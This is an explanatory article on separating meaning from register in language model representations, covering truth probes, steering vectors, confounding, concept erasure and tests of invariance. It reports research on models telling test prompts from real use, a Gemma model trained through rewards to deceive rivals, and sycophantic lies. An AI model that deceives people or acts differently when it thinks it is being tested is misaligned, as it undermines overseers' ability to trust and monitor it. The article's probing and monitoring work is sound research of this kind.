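# Separating meaning from register in language model representations

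## What do content, register and direction mean here?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It turns each piece of a passage into a long list of numbers, and these numbers often vary in an orderly way with content. For example, a boundary tends to separate the numbers for true statements from those for false ones. Similar boundaries seem to exist for whether the model will refuse a request and for which of two conflicting instructions it will follow. Register is the linguists' term for the variety of language that suits a situation, such as textbook prose, a clinical note, casual chat or a statute. Most work on these boundaries uses texts in one register, usually a formal one, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to other registers.

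Take one medical claim, written four ways:

- Textbook sentence: Metformin lowers blood glucose chiefly by reducing glucose production in the liver.
- Casual message: metformin mostly just gets your liver to make less sugar lol
- Clinical note: Metformin: ↓ BG, mainly via ↓ hepatic glucose output.
- Line in a story: "It quiets the liver," the doctor said, and slid the metformin across the desk. "Less sugar overnight, less in your blood by morning."

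A pharmacist would recognise the same claim in all four, although "metformin" is the only word they share. Do the model's representations of them also have one thing in common?

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running total, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), like most of the field, calls the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model holds at one layer and one token position. In the smaller models that most of these studies use, it contains a few thousand numbers.

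An experimenter therefore has to choose a layer and a position. Most choose the final token because, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains, information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. But the choice can determine the result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked in six models for a signal that separates test prompts from ordinary use. In five of them, the last-token signal peaked in the middle or late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it appeared only in the first few layers and was near chance after that, so for this model the study also averaged the scores over every token of the prompt.

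Token position matters even more when register varies, because a casual message may end in "lol" and a textbook sentence in a full stop. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, deal with this by asking the model the same yes/no question about medical correctness in every register and taking the activation at the question's last token.

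A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. For an activation x, a logistic-regression probe computes

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · x)

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w until the output is high for texts that have the property and low for texts that lack it. The weights are themselves a vector, so they define a direction in activation space, and w · x measures how far along that direction a text lies. If the property is a piece of content, such as "this claim is true", the result is a content direction.

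Subtraction gives a content direction without any training. The experimenter averages the activations of texts with the property (μ₊) and of texts without it (μ₋), then takes the difference of means, θ = μ₊ − μ₋. To classify a new text, the experimenter projects its activation onto θ and checks which side of the midpoint between the two averages it falls on. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes the method as one that "captures whatever linear signal best separates the two conditions", so if the true examples happen to be more formal than the false ones, θ will contain some formality along with some truth.

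Different methods can find different directions that separate the same two classes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) concerns whether a model obeys its operator's instruction or its user's when the two conflict. The difference of means and the logistic-regression direction both separated the outcomes cleanly, yet their absolute cosine similarity, averaged over layers, was only 0.069. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. A difference of means points from one class average to the other, however widely individual texts vary along that direction, while logistic regression can rely on a small difference between the classes if it is consistent. A model therefore has no single "truth direction". The direction found depends on the method and the data, so a comparison between registers has to use the same method for each.

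Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Mishra and colleagues test their probes on 100 medical facts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. This gives 10,000 possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect text, and an AUROC of 0.8 means that the probe ranks 8,000 of them correctly. AUROC does not depend on the threshold between "true" and "false". A probe could therefore rank casual messages perfectly among themselves but score all of them above textbook sentences. A threshold chosen to separate true from false textbook sentences would then label every casual message "true".

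Directions can also change what a model writes. A steering vector is a vector that an experimenter adds to the model's activations as it generates text:

a′(x) = a(x) + λv

Here a(x) is the original activation, v the steering vector and λ the steering strength. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024) builds v for a given style by averaging the activations of sentences in that style and subtracting the average for all the other styles. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) builds one such vector for every layer and adds it at that layer. The same subtraction can yield a content direction, so whether a vector is labeled content or style depends on how the researcher sorted the texts. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports that a direction can separate two conditions perfectly when used as a probe and still fail to steer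 the model.

### Register, and what it is not

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as "a variety associated with a particular situation of use (including particular communicative purposes)". They describe a register by its situation, the linguistic features that are common in it, and the reasons those features suit that situation. Face-to-face conversation, for example, is full of "I", "you" and questions because the speakers are dealing with each other directly. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, stresses that the situation defines the register and that the features by which readers recognise it are secondary. He also complains that computing researchers often treat "register", "genre" and "text type" as loose synonyms.

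The standard way to measure register comes from the linguist Douglas Biber. In 1988 he counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar (past-tense verbs, contractions, prepositions and so on) in texts from 23 registers. He then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of features that rise and fall together, and found six groups, which he called dimensions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) names both ends of each dimension. In plainer words, they are:

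| Dimension | A high score means the text is | A low score means the text is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | involved (personal, interactive) | informational (dense, carefully worded) |
| 2 | narrative | not narrative |
| 3 | reliant on the situation to show what it refers to | explicit about what it refers to |
| 4 | openly persuasive | neutral exposition |
| 5 | abstract | not abstract |
| 6 | elaborated on the spot, as in speech | tightly integrated |

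Dimensions 1 and 2 matter most here. Biber and Egbert (2024), in *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation*, list first- and second-person pronouns, contractions, present-tense verbs, hedges and emphatics at the involved end of dimension 1. Nouns, long words, prepositions and attributive adjectives mark the informational end. A text's score is the sum of its scores on these features. Face-to-face conversation averages about 35, personal letters about 20, general fiction close to 0 and academic prose about −15. Register accounts for 84 percent of the variation in these scores. On dimension 2, past-tense verbs, third-person pronouns and verbs of communication such as "said" move a text towards the narrative end, where all kinds of fiction lie. Versions of both dimensions have appeared in nearly every later study of this type, including studies of Spanish,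 Korean, Somali and Czech.

The four metformin texts are too short to score this way. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, say the features become stable at about 400 tokens. Many probing experiments use single sentences or short questions, so their registers are mostly labels that a researcher gave to a rewriting instruction, and nobody has measured where the texts fall on Biber's dimensions. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, describe their four registers by example: formal textbook prose, full sentences in lay vocabulary for patients, abbreviated fragments for clinical notes, and lowercase text with fillers such as "tbh" for the colloquial version.

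Register is easily confused with style and genre. For Biber and Conrad, style reflects the aesthetic preferences of a writer or a period, whereas the features of a register serve a function. Genre concerns the conventional structure of a complete text, such as how a letter opens and closes. Computing researchers distinguish these concepts less carefully. Yang and Carpuat (2025) point out in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* that the field's "style transfer" tasks include both formality, which is closer to register, and positive or negative sentiment, which is arguably content. A "style vector" for joy, as in the steering work above, may therefore change what a text asserts as well as how it sounds.

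Format is the layout of a text or task. It can change while register stays the same, as when an exam question goes from multiple choice to free answer but is still written in exam prose. Language is also separate from register, since French has textbooks and chat just as English does. Topic is harder to separate. In the systemic-functional school of linguistics, which Argamon also surveys, three things determine register: field (the kind and domain of the activity), tenor (the relationship between writer and audience) and mode (the channel and the organisation of the text). Field includes much of what other people call topic, so an experimenter who rewrites a medical fact casually but keeps the medical content fixed varies only tenor and mode.

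### Why register is hard to isolate

Register is hard to isolate in an experiment because each register suits a particular kind of situation, which also tends to determine the topic, audience and purpose. For example, people write clinical notes about patients, for colleagues and in a hurry, and they rarely use that register for other topics, such as football.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on traits such as "better vibes" or life expectancy. They put the questions inside framing prompts, which presented the model as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or gave it no stated task. Naming the task, they note, sets register, audience and point of view all at once. News articles and school essays are both formal but have different readers, and the vlog script is as informal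 as the Reddit post but requires the first person. Across 300 comparisons, each between two situations for one model and one trait, the choices differed significantly in 37 percent, and in 31 percent of those on traits with a factual answer. The results show that a change of situation can alter a model's judgements as well as its tone, but register is only one of several possible causes, and the results don't show what happens in the models' activations.

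Text type can also be predicted from a model's activations. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) fed Mistral-7B passages of five types (instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative and code), averaged the activations over each passage and trained simple classifiers to predict the type. The best reached an F1 score of 0.98, where F1 combines the share of a type's cases that a classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and 1 is perfect. On a corpus of web pages with eight overlapping categories, the best score was 0.71. The classifiers did worse on a copy of the model with random weights, so training probably gave the model something useful for the task. That could be topic or vocabulary as easily as text type, particularly when one of the types is computer code, so the control doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that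 its probes do not rest on spurious correlation. The result does show that a signal correlated with text type is available at most depths of the network. When register and content are confounded, meaning that they vary together in the data, a probe for content can use that signal.

The obvious remedy is the matched rewrite, a second version of a text with the same content in a different register. Mishra and colleagues define registers as configurations of vocabulary and syntax "that hold meaning constant while varying surface form". This definition is narrower than Biber and Conrad's and is convenient for an experiment, but it assumes that both versions have the same meaning, which researchers have to check for each pair of texts.

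The assumption is often reasonable for shifts in formality. The casual message and the clinical note about metformin make the same claim as the textbook sentence, with "mostly" and "mainly" in place of "chiefly". But hedges and emphatics, which are among the features that make a text sound involved, can also change the strength of a claim. Adding "kind of", for example, makes a sentence chattier but also weakens what it asserts.

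Narrative and figurative shifts change more than vocabulary and grammar. In the story, the doctor makes the claim and the author does not vouch for it; a novelist could give the same line to a quack. "It quiets the liver" is not literally true, and the reader has to work out which property of the liver the metaphor concerns. The word "chiefly" is also missing. If a truth probe gives the story a lower score than the textbook sentence, it may have failed to detect the same claim in a different form, or it may have responded correctly to a text that does not assert the claim. Biber's dimensions do not help decide between these explanations, because they are based on local features of vocabulary and grammar, which do not distinguish a metaphor from a literal statement.

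Invariance means that a model represents the same content in the same way when the register changes. Testing for it requires first checking that the content really is the same. Monitoring and control both depend on this property. In monitoring, a probe reads a model's activations and flags, say, a false medical answer before it reaches anyone. A clinical assistant may get the same question in a student's exam prose, a patient's lay terms or a hospital's shorthand, and a probe that works only on the exam prose would give people false confidence about the other two. In control, someone who steers a model towards accuracy, or towards obeying a rule, needs the steering vector to have that effect in a chat as well as in a report, preferably without making every answer sound like a textbook.

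## How does register get into a direction meant for content?

When the true texts in a dataset are more formal than the false ones, the difference of means captures formality as well as truth. A simple model shows how much of each gets into the direction.

### An additive model

Let y be 1 for a true text and 0 for a false one, and let r be 1 for a formal text and 0 for a casual one. Assume that truth and formality each add a fixed vector to the activation h:

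h = y·c + r·s + noise

Here c is the content vector, s is the register vector, and the noise averages to zero for every kind of text. The average activation of the true texts is then c plus s times the share of true texts that are formal. For the false texts it is just s times the share of false texts that are formal. Subtracting gives the difference of means:

θ = c + [P(r=1 | y=1) − P(r=1 | y=0)]·s

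The bracket is the gap in formality between the two classes. If the gap is zero, θ equals c. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states more generally that the difference of means approximately isolates the target direction when everything else has a similar average in both groups. Sample size does not appear in the bracket, so a million texts with the same imbalance would give the same share of register, measured more precisely.

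### A worked example

Let c = (1, 0) and s = (0, 3). The first coordinate then carries only content and the second only register, and register has the larger effect. If 90 percent of the true texts and 10 percent of the false texts are formal, then

θ = (1, 0) + (0.9 − 0.1)·(0, 3) = (1, 2.4)

The probe's score for a text is θ·h, which is the first coordinate plus 2.4 times the second. Leaving out the noise, there are four kinds of text:

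| Text | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (1, 3) | 1 + 7.2 = 8.2 |
| True, casual | (1, 0) | 1 |
| False, formal | (0, 3) | 7.2 |
| False, casual | (0, 0) | 0 |

AUROC compares true texts with false ones, and the probe misranks a pair only when the true text is casual (score 1) and the false text is formal (score 7.2). The AUROC is therefore 1 minus the product of the share of true texts that are casual and the share of false texts that are formal.

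| Test data | True texts that are formal | False texts that are formal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 90% | 10% | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 |
| Register balanced | 50% | 50% | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Correlation reversed | 10% | 90% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 |

Every row uses the same probe and the same model representations, and only the mixture of test texts changes. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, use the general form of this calculation, in which the overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for each pairing of groups, weighted by how common each pairing is. A researcher can therefore compute the AUROC separately for formal texts and for casual texts. In the example, both are 1, even on the data where the overall AUROC is 0.19.

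The threshold adds to the problem. True texts score 7.48 on average and false texts 0.72, so the midpoint is 4.1. All formal texts score above it and all casual texts below. With the threshold set there, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 labels texts purely by register. Its accuracy is 90 percent on data like the training set, 50 percent on balanced data and 10 percent when the correlation between register and truth reverses.

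Noise also weakens the ranking within each register. If we add independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each coordinate, true and false texts in the same register still differ by 1 on average, but the score now includes the register coordinate's noise multiplied by 2.4. The within-register AUROC is 0.71, compared with 0.92 for a probe that points along c. The three overall figures fall to 0.94, 0.60 and 0.14.

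A probe that takes account of how texts vary within each class does better, although it does not escape the problem. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare the difference of means with the Fisher discriminant,

w = Σ_W⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within the classes. The inverse reduces the weight of directions in which texts of the same class vary widely. Register is such a direction here, because a tenth of each class is in the less common register. With the same noise, the Fisher discriminant points along (1, 0.57) and its AUROCs are 0.97, 0.74 and 0.33. It still uses register because register really does predict truth in the training data. The noisier the content signal, the more it pays to rely on register, and with very heavy noise the discriminant returns almost to (1, 2.4). Logistic regression finds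 the same direction, Sadeghi and Becker note, when both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, so trained probes are open to the problem as well.

### Perfect confounding

Now suppose that every true text is formal and every false text is casual. Then y equals r throughout the data, and the model reduces to

h = y·(c + s) + noise

The activations depend only on the sum c + s. The vectors c = (1, 0) and s = (0, 3) would produce the same data as c = (0, 3) and s = (1, 0), or as c = (1, 3) with no register vector. This is perfect confounding, and no analysis of the same data can distinguish c from s. A larger sample from the same source, cross-validation, or a more sophisticated probe would not help, because y would still equal r in every text.

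The researcher needs a new combination of content and register, such as true casual texts. Subtracting the average representation of the false casual texts from that of the true casual texts gives the content difference c. If the additive model holds, subtracting c from the known sum c + s gives the register difference s.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls the same problem "perfect aliasing" and sets up a case where the confounder is the answer the task prescribes. A prompt states a secret bit, which the model must report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the truth and the prescribed answer must add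 up to 1.

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that learned through rewards to deceive rivals, the probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials at the final layer. It ranked those trials almost perfectly by the prescribed answer instead. A probe trained on both kinds of trial ranked new rival trials perfectly by the true bit, so the information was still there. But that probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. In two other models, the ally-trained probe still followed the truth on rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. When two properties are perfectly confounded in the training data, a probe may therefore follow either one on new data.

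### When the content direction depends on register

The additive model assumes that truth shifts an activation by the same vector c in both registers. An interaction term drops that assumption:

h = y·c + r·s + y·r·m + noise

The vector m appears only when a text is both true and formal. Truth therefore shifts casual texts by c and formal texts by c + m. If half of each class is formal, the true texts average c + s/2 + m/2 and the false texts s/2. The difference of means is

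θ = c + m/2

which lies halfway between the content directions of the two registers.

If m = −2c, this direction vanishes, because truth shifts casual texts by c and formal texts by −c, and the two shifts cancel. A probe trained on one register would rank that register correctly and the other backwards. No linear probe could rank both correctly, since its score would have to increase along both c and −c.

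Most cases would be less extreme. Suppose truth shifts casual texts by (1, 0) and formal texts by (0, 1). The balanced direction, (0.5, 0.5), is at 45 degrees to each shift and ranks true texts above false ones on average in both registers. With equal noise in every direction, it keeps 71 percent of the separation given by each register's own direction. Some single direction works in both registers unless the two content vectors point exactly opposite ways. A shared probe's success therefore does not establish invariance, because the probe can succeed even when a model encodes the content along perpendicular directions in the two registers.

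The register component in the worked example came from how the researcher collected the texts, and a better sample would remove it. The vector m, by contrast, is a property of the model. With texts for all four combinations of content and register, a researcher can estimate m by computing the average difference between true and false texts in the formal register and subtracting the same difference in the casual register.

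Language models do show interactions of this kind, although the clearest published example concerns negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted this model to the activations of true and false statements:

activation ≈ mean of the dataset + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, such as "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'." The step from false to true therefore points along t_G + t_P in affirmative statements and along t_G − t_P in negated ones. In LLaMA3-8B, on topics held out from the fit, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

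A direction trained only on affirmative statements mixes t_G with t_P, which explains why earlier truth probes failed on negated statements. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and keeps t_G, just as balancing gives c + m/2 above. Bürger and colleagues' result shows that the content direction can depend on another property of the text. It is not evidence that register is such a property, because negation changes what a sentence asserts and a change of register is not supposed to.

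### Balancing the training data

Matched rewrites remove the gap in formality because every claim, true or false, appears once in each register. The bracket in the formula for θ is then zero. The rewrites also supply all four combinations of content and register, so the researcher can estimate c, s and m separately.

Mishra and colleagues built a benchmark this way. They drew 500 questions from a medical exam, paired each with its correct answer and one incorrect option, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write every pair in all four registers, for a total of 4,000 texts. This design balances only what the rewriter holds constant. If the rewriter hedges more when it puts a false claim into casual language, hedging is confounded with falsehood even though the dataset looks balanced. Mishra and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with texts by a second model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They also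 repeated the analysis without the incorrect versions that their judges had marked as unfaithful, and tested the probe on 84 unedited questions from members of the public. Rewriting does not remove other differences between correct answers and an exam's wrong options, and it does not change m.

Mixed-register training puts several registers into one training set, whether or not the texts match. The same formula applies, so mixing helps only if truth is about equally common in each register. Adding a thousand casual texts, most of them false, to a set of true textbook sentences would strengthen the confounding. Mishra and colleagues train their mixed probe on an equal share of each register and use the same number of facts as for the textbook-only probe, so extra facts cannot explain any gain from mixing.

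Scores can also be misleading when balanced data gives exactly the right difference of means. Suppose c is still (1, 0), but s has length 3 and makes an angle of 60 degrees with c. With balanced data, θ = c. But s points partly along c, so every formal text scores 1.5 higher than its casual counterpart. A false formal text then scores 1.5 and a true casual text only 1, so the AUROC on balanced data is 0.75, the same as for the confounded probe above. A trained classifier can correct for this by tilting its direction away from s, which the difference of means cannot do.

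In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested mixed training across types of truth and lying, though not across registers. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on, for example, empirical or logical truths had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the types together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Poor transfer between two conditions is therefore weak evidence that they share no direction, because training on one condition may fail to find a direction that works for both.

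### Averaging over framing prompts

Researchers often build steering vectors from pairs of prompts instead of labelled texts. They prompt the model for a behaviour and for its opposite, then subtract one set of activations from the other. The resulting vector also reflects how the prompts were worded. A common remedy is to repeat the subtraction with several framing prompts and average the results.

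Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, used five pairs of prompts for each concept and applied each pair to 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors. One can think of each as

v = c + b + e

where b is an unwanted component common to all the pairs and e is peculiar to one of them. Averaging shrinks e but leaves b at full strength. If all five prompts that ask for honesty also lead to more formal answers than their counterparts do, the average will include that formality. More framings help only if their registers vary independently of the concept.

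The concept's own direction may also change from one context to another. Robertson and colleagues call this "granularity" and measure how far the difference vectors disagree. For some concepts, different prompts gave similar directions for the same question, but the direction changed from question to question. The average is then a compromise like c + m/2. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have a lower best steering score (a correlation of −0.46) and to need a longer search for good settings (0.44). The correlations are moderate, and the contexts differed in more than register, but the results suggest that averaging is least effective where the content direction itself varies.

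### Erasing register from the activations

A researcher who cannot balance the texts may try to remove register from the activations instead. The most direct way is to project out the register vector. If ŝ is s scaled to length 1, the projection is

h′ = h − (ŝ·h)ŝ

The operation applies to the content vector too. If φ is the angle between c and s, what is left of c has the squared length

|c′|² = |c|²(1 − cos²φ)

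Removing the register component from c leaves c unchanged if it is at 90 degrees to the register direction. At 60 degrees the cosine is one half, so c loses a quarter of its squared length, and at 30 degrees it loses three quarters. In the 60-degree example above, c = (1, 0) becomes (0.75, −0.43). Formal and casual versions of a claim get the same score along the new direction, but the scores of true and false texts are closer together.

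This calculation assumes that the researcher knows s. Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, estimates the directions to remove. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property, project its weight vector out of the activations, train another classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier beats a simple guess. For a property with two values the result is

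P = P_m … P₁P₀, where P_i = I − w_i w_iᵀ / |w_i|²

with w_i the weights of the classifier from round i and I the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. A formality classifier that ignores topic is one use they suggest, but they tested the method mainly on gender. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy in telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent. A small neural network still managed 85 percent, so the information had become harder for a linear classifier to use without disappearing. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference between the class averages gives similar protection against linear classifiers, and that later rounds of INLP had much the same effect as random projections. Extra rounds may therefore remove content for little benefit.

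A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all the classes have the same average activation. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the unwanted direction in the rescaled space, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two registers whose average activations differ by δ, the formula simplifies to

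r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁺(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁺δ]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and Σ⁺ its inverse, or the nearest equivalent if it has none. The fraction estimates how formal a text is, and LEACE moves its activation back along δ by that amount. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain projection is the special case in which the activations have an average of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

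LEACE can sometimes spare content that plain projection would damage. In the 60-degree example with balanced data and no noise, it removes s and leaves c at full length. But this does not help a newly trained probe. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that all projections that remove the same direction lead to the same predictions once a linear classifier is retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The choice of projection matters when the rest of the system is fixed, as the later layers of a language model are. For such cases the paper proposes SPLICE, which removes the unwanted property and keeps the covariance between the activations and the content label unchanged.

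All these methods run into trouble if the researcher estimates δ from confounded texts. Under the additive model, the difference between the average formal and the average casual text is

δ = s + [P(y=1 | r=1) − P(y=1 | r=0)]·c

so the register direction contains content, just as the content direction contained register. In the worked example, with equal numbers of true and false texts, δ = (0.8, 3). Once that direction is gone, a single coordinate remains, proportional to 3h₁ − 0.8h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two coordinates of the activation. True and false texts in the same register differ by 3 on it, but a true formal text and a false casual one differ by only 0.6, and such pairs make up 81 percent of all comparisons in data like the training set. With the same noise as before, the AUROC on such data is 0.67, compared with 0.92 for a probe along c. Register is also still there: among true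 texts, the casual ones average 3 on the remaining coordinate and the formal ones 0.6.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If content and an unwanted attribute are correlated in the data, a linear eraser cannot hide the attribute both across the whole dataset and among texts with the same content label without also destroying the linear content signal. Their own data are images. In one set of chest X-rays, 88 percent of those with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. After LEACE was applied to remove information about the chest tube from the models' representations, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

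Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the attribute's average difference within each content class. With it, a linear classifier for the diagnosis regained most of the accuracy it had lost under LEACE. Ravfogel and colleagues had made a similar change to INLP, training each round's classifier on examples from a single class. In the worked example, erasing register separately within the true texts and within the false texts would remove s and leave c unchanged.

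This remedy again needs texts of all four kinds, so it doesn't help with perfect confounding. It can also fail completely if the content direction depends on register. With m = −2c, the formal and casual averages differ by s among false texts and by s − 2c among true ones. Removing both differences also removes c, and a linear probe can then no longer tell true texts from false ones.

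## What evidence would show that a content direction is invariant?

A probe's success in two registers does not establish invariance, so researchers need further evidence. The table lists five tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Refitted probe | A probe trained anew in each register separates true from false texts there |
| Frozen probe | A probe trained in one register ranks true texts above false ones in the others |
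| Alignment | Directions estimated in two registers are as close as two estimates from one register |
| Threshold | A cutoff set in one register separates true from false texts in all of them |
| Causal effect | The same push along the direction changes the model's output equally in each register |

### Five tests of increasing strength

Suppose that false texts have the activation (0, 0) in both registers, while true texts have (1, 0) in textbook prose and (0, 1) in casual messages. A probe refitted in each register separates true texts from false ones perfectly. A probe trained on textbook prose and then frozen uses only the first coordinate, which is 0 for every casual text, so its AUROC on casual messages is 0.5. The refitted probes show that truth can be decoded in both registers, even though the two truth directions are perpendicular.

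Running both kinds of probe also helps explain why a probe does worse in a new register. In the medical benchmark of Mishra and colleagues, a probe trained on textbook versions had an average AUROC of 0.780 on new textbook facts and 0.631 on clinical notes. A probe trained on clinical notes scored 0.684 on clinical notes. Training on clinical notes therefore recovers about a third of the loss. The remaining loss suggests that correctness is harder to read from clinical notes along any single direction.

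A test of invariance has to freeze the choice of layer as well as the weights. Mishra and colleagues found an average drop of 0.095 across the three other registers when they picked the best layer for each register by its test score. The average drop was 0.160 when they picked one layer per model using only textbook texts, as someone with no data from the other registers would have to.

A frozen probe can transfer even when the content direction has moved. If true casual texts lie at (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), and each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the textbook probe still ranks casual texts almost perfectly. But the cosine similarity between the two content directions is only 0.6, so the alignment test fails.

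Alignment needs a yardstick because two estimates of the same direction never match exactly. Suppose a researcher computes the difference of means from n true and n false texts, in a space with d dimensions and noise of standard deviation σ in each. Two independent estimates of the same content vector c then have a cosine similarity of about

|c|² / (|c|² + 2dσ²/n)

With |c| = 1, d = 4,000, σ = 0.1 and n = 200, this is 0.71, so a similarity of 0.71 between registers is what identical directions would give. To find this value in real data, a researcher can estimate the direction twice in each register, from separate sets of facts. Dividing the similarity between registers by the geometric mean of the two within-register similarities roughly corrects for noise. If both within-register similarities were 0.71, an observed 0.43 between registers would suggest a true value of about 0.6. The estimates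 from different registers should also come from different facts, because shared facts can inflate their similarity. The same method works for directions measured under different framing prompts.

Two registers can share the same content direction and still need different thresholds. Suppose a probe gives false texts a score of 0 and true texts a score of 1 in one register, but 10 and 11 in another. Its AUROC is 1 within each register but 0.75 on the pooled data, because a true text with a score of 1 ranks below a false text with a score of 10. A cutoff of 0.5 classifies every text in the first register correctly but labels every text in the second "true".

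Real probes show large shifts of this kind. For Llama-3-8B, Mishra and colleagues found that the best cutoff on the probe's 0-to-1 output was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patient language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text. They used the best layer for each register, so part of the variation may come from comparing different layers. They also chose the cutoffs using the test texts, which makes the accuracies optimistic.

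A probe can use the same threshold in every register even if the direction's causal effect differs between them. For example, the later layers might use the content coordinate to choose an answer when the text is formal but not when it is casual. The probe's scores would be identical in the two registers, but pushing the activation along the direction would change the answers only for formal text.

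Even within a single kind of text, a direction that predicts a property accurately can have a relatively weak effect on the model's behavior. Sadeghi and Becker found that their best probe directions for truthfulness had AUROCs of at least 0.96 in three models. As steering vectors, these directions changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference of means did. To keep side effects equal, they scaled each vector to disturb the models' next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. A comparison between registers would need neutral sentences in each register, because a vector that barely affects predictions on textbook prose might disrupt them on casual text.

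The tests are not strictly ordered. Steering adds a difference to the activation, so a vector may work equally well in two registers whose scores differ by 10 points. Which tests matter also depends on the use. Monitoring requires a frozen probe and a threshold that transfer, whatever causes the signal, while steering with a concept vector requires the causal test.

### Controls

A benchmark of rewrites contains several versions of each fact. If a researcher splits the texts at random, the casual version of a training fact can end up in the test set, and the probe may score well on it because it learned that fact's vocabulary. Splitting by fact prevents this by keeping all versions of a fact, correct and incorrect, on the same side of the split. An earlier version of Mishra and colleagues' evaluation tested the other registers on training facts as well as new ones. It gave an average drop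 of 0.053 instead of 0.095, so the overlap had hidden nearly half of the drop.

Another standard control is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which should reduce its score to chance. In the same study, the shuffled probes averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. Picking the best of many layers by test score therefore raises the score that luck alone can produce. Mishra and colleagues take the shuffled-label result as confirmation that their probe detects correctness, but shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and every confounder, so a probe that relied entirely on text length would also drop to chance.

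A control task uses labels that are arbitrary but consistent, such as one coin flip for each drug name. If a probe can learn these labels and predict them for new sentences about the same drugs, it can memorise vocabulary. A truth probe trained on similar data has to score clearly higher than the control probe before its score is good evidence that it detects truth.

To check for surface cues, a probe should be compared with a baseline that uses no language model. A bag-of-words classifier uses only how often each word occurs in a text, so if it matches the probe, vocabulary may explain the result. Length can also predict correctness. The rewriter in Mishra and colleagues' benchmark tended to make correct answers longer, and a classifier that used only word count had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten registers. Word count was nearly useless on the original exam options (0.52), but a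 probe trained and tested in the same way still averaged 0.653, so length is not the whole signal. It predicts correctness better in some rewrites than in others, so it could still contribute to the differences between registers, although Mishra and colleagues say that none of their comparisons depends on it.

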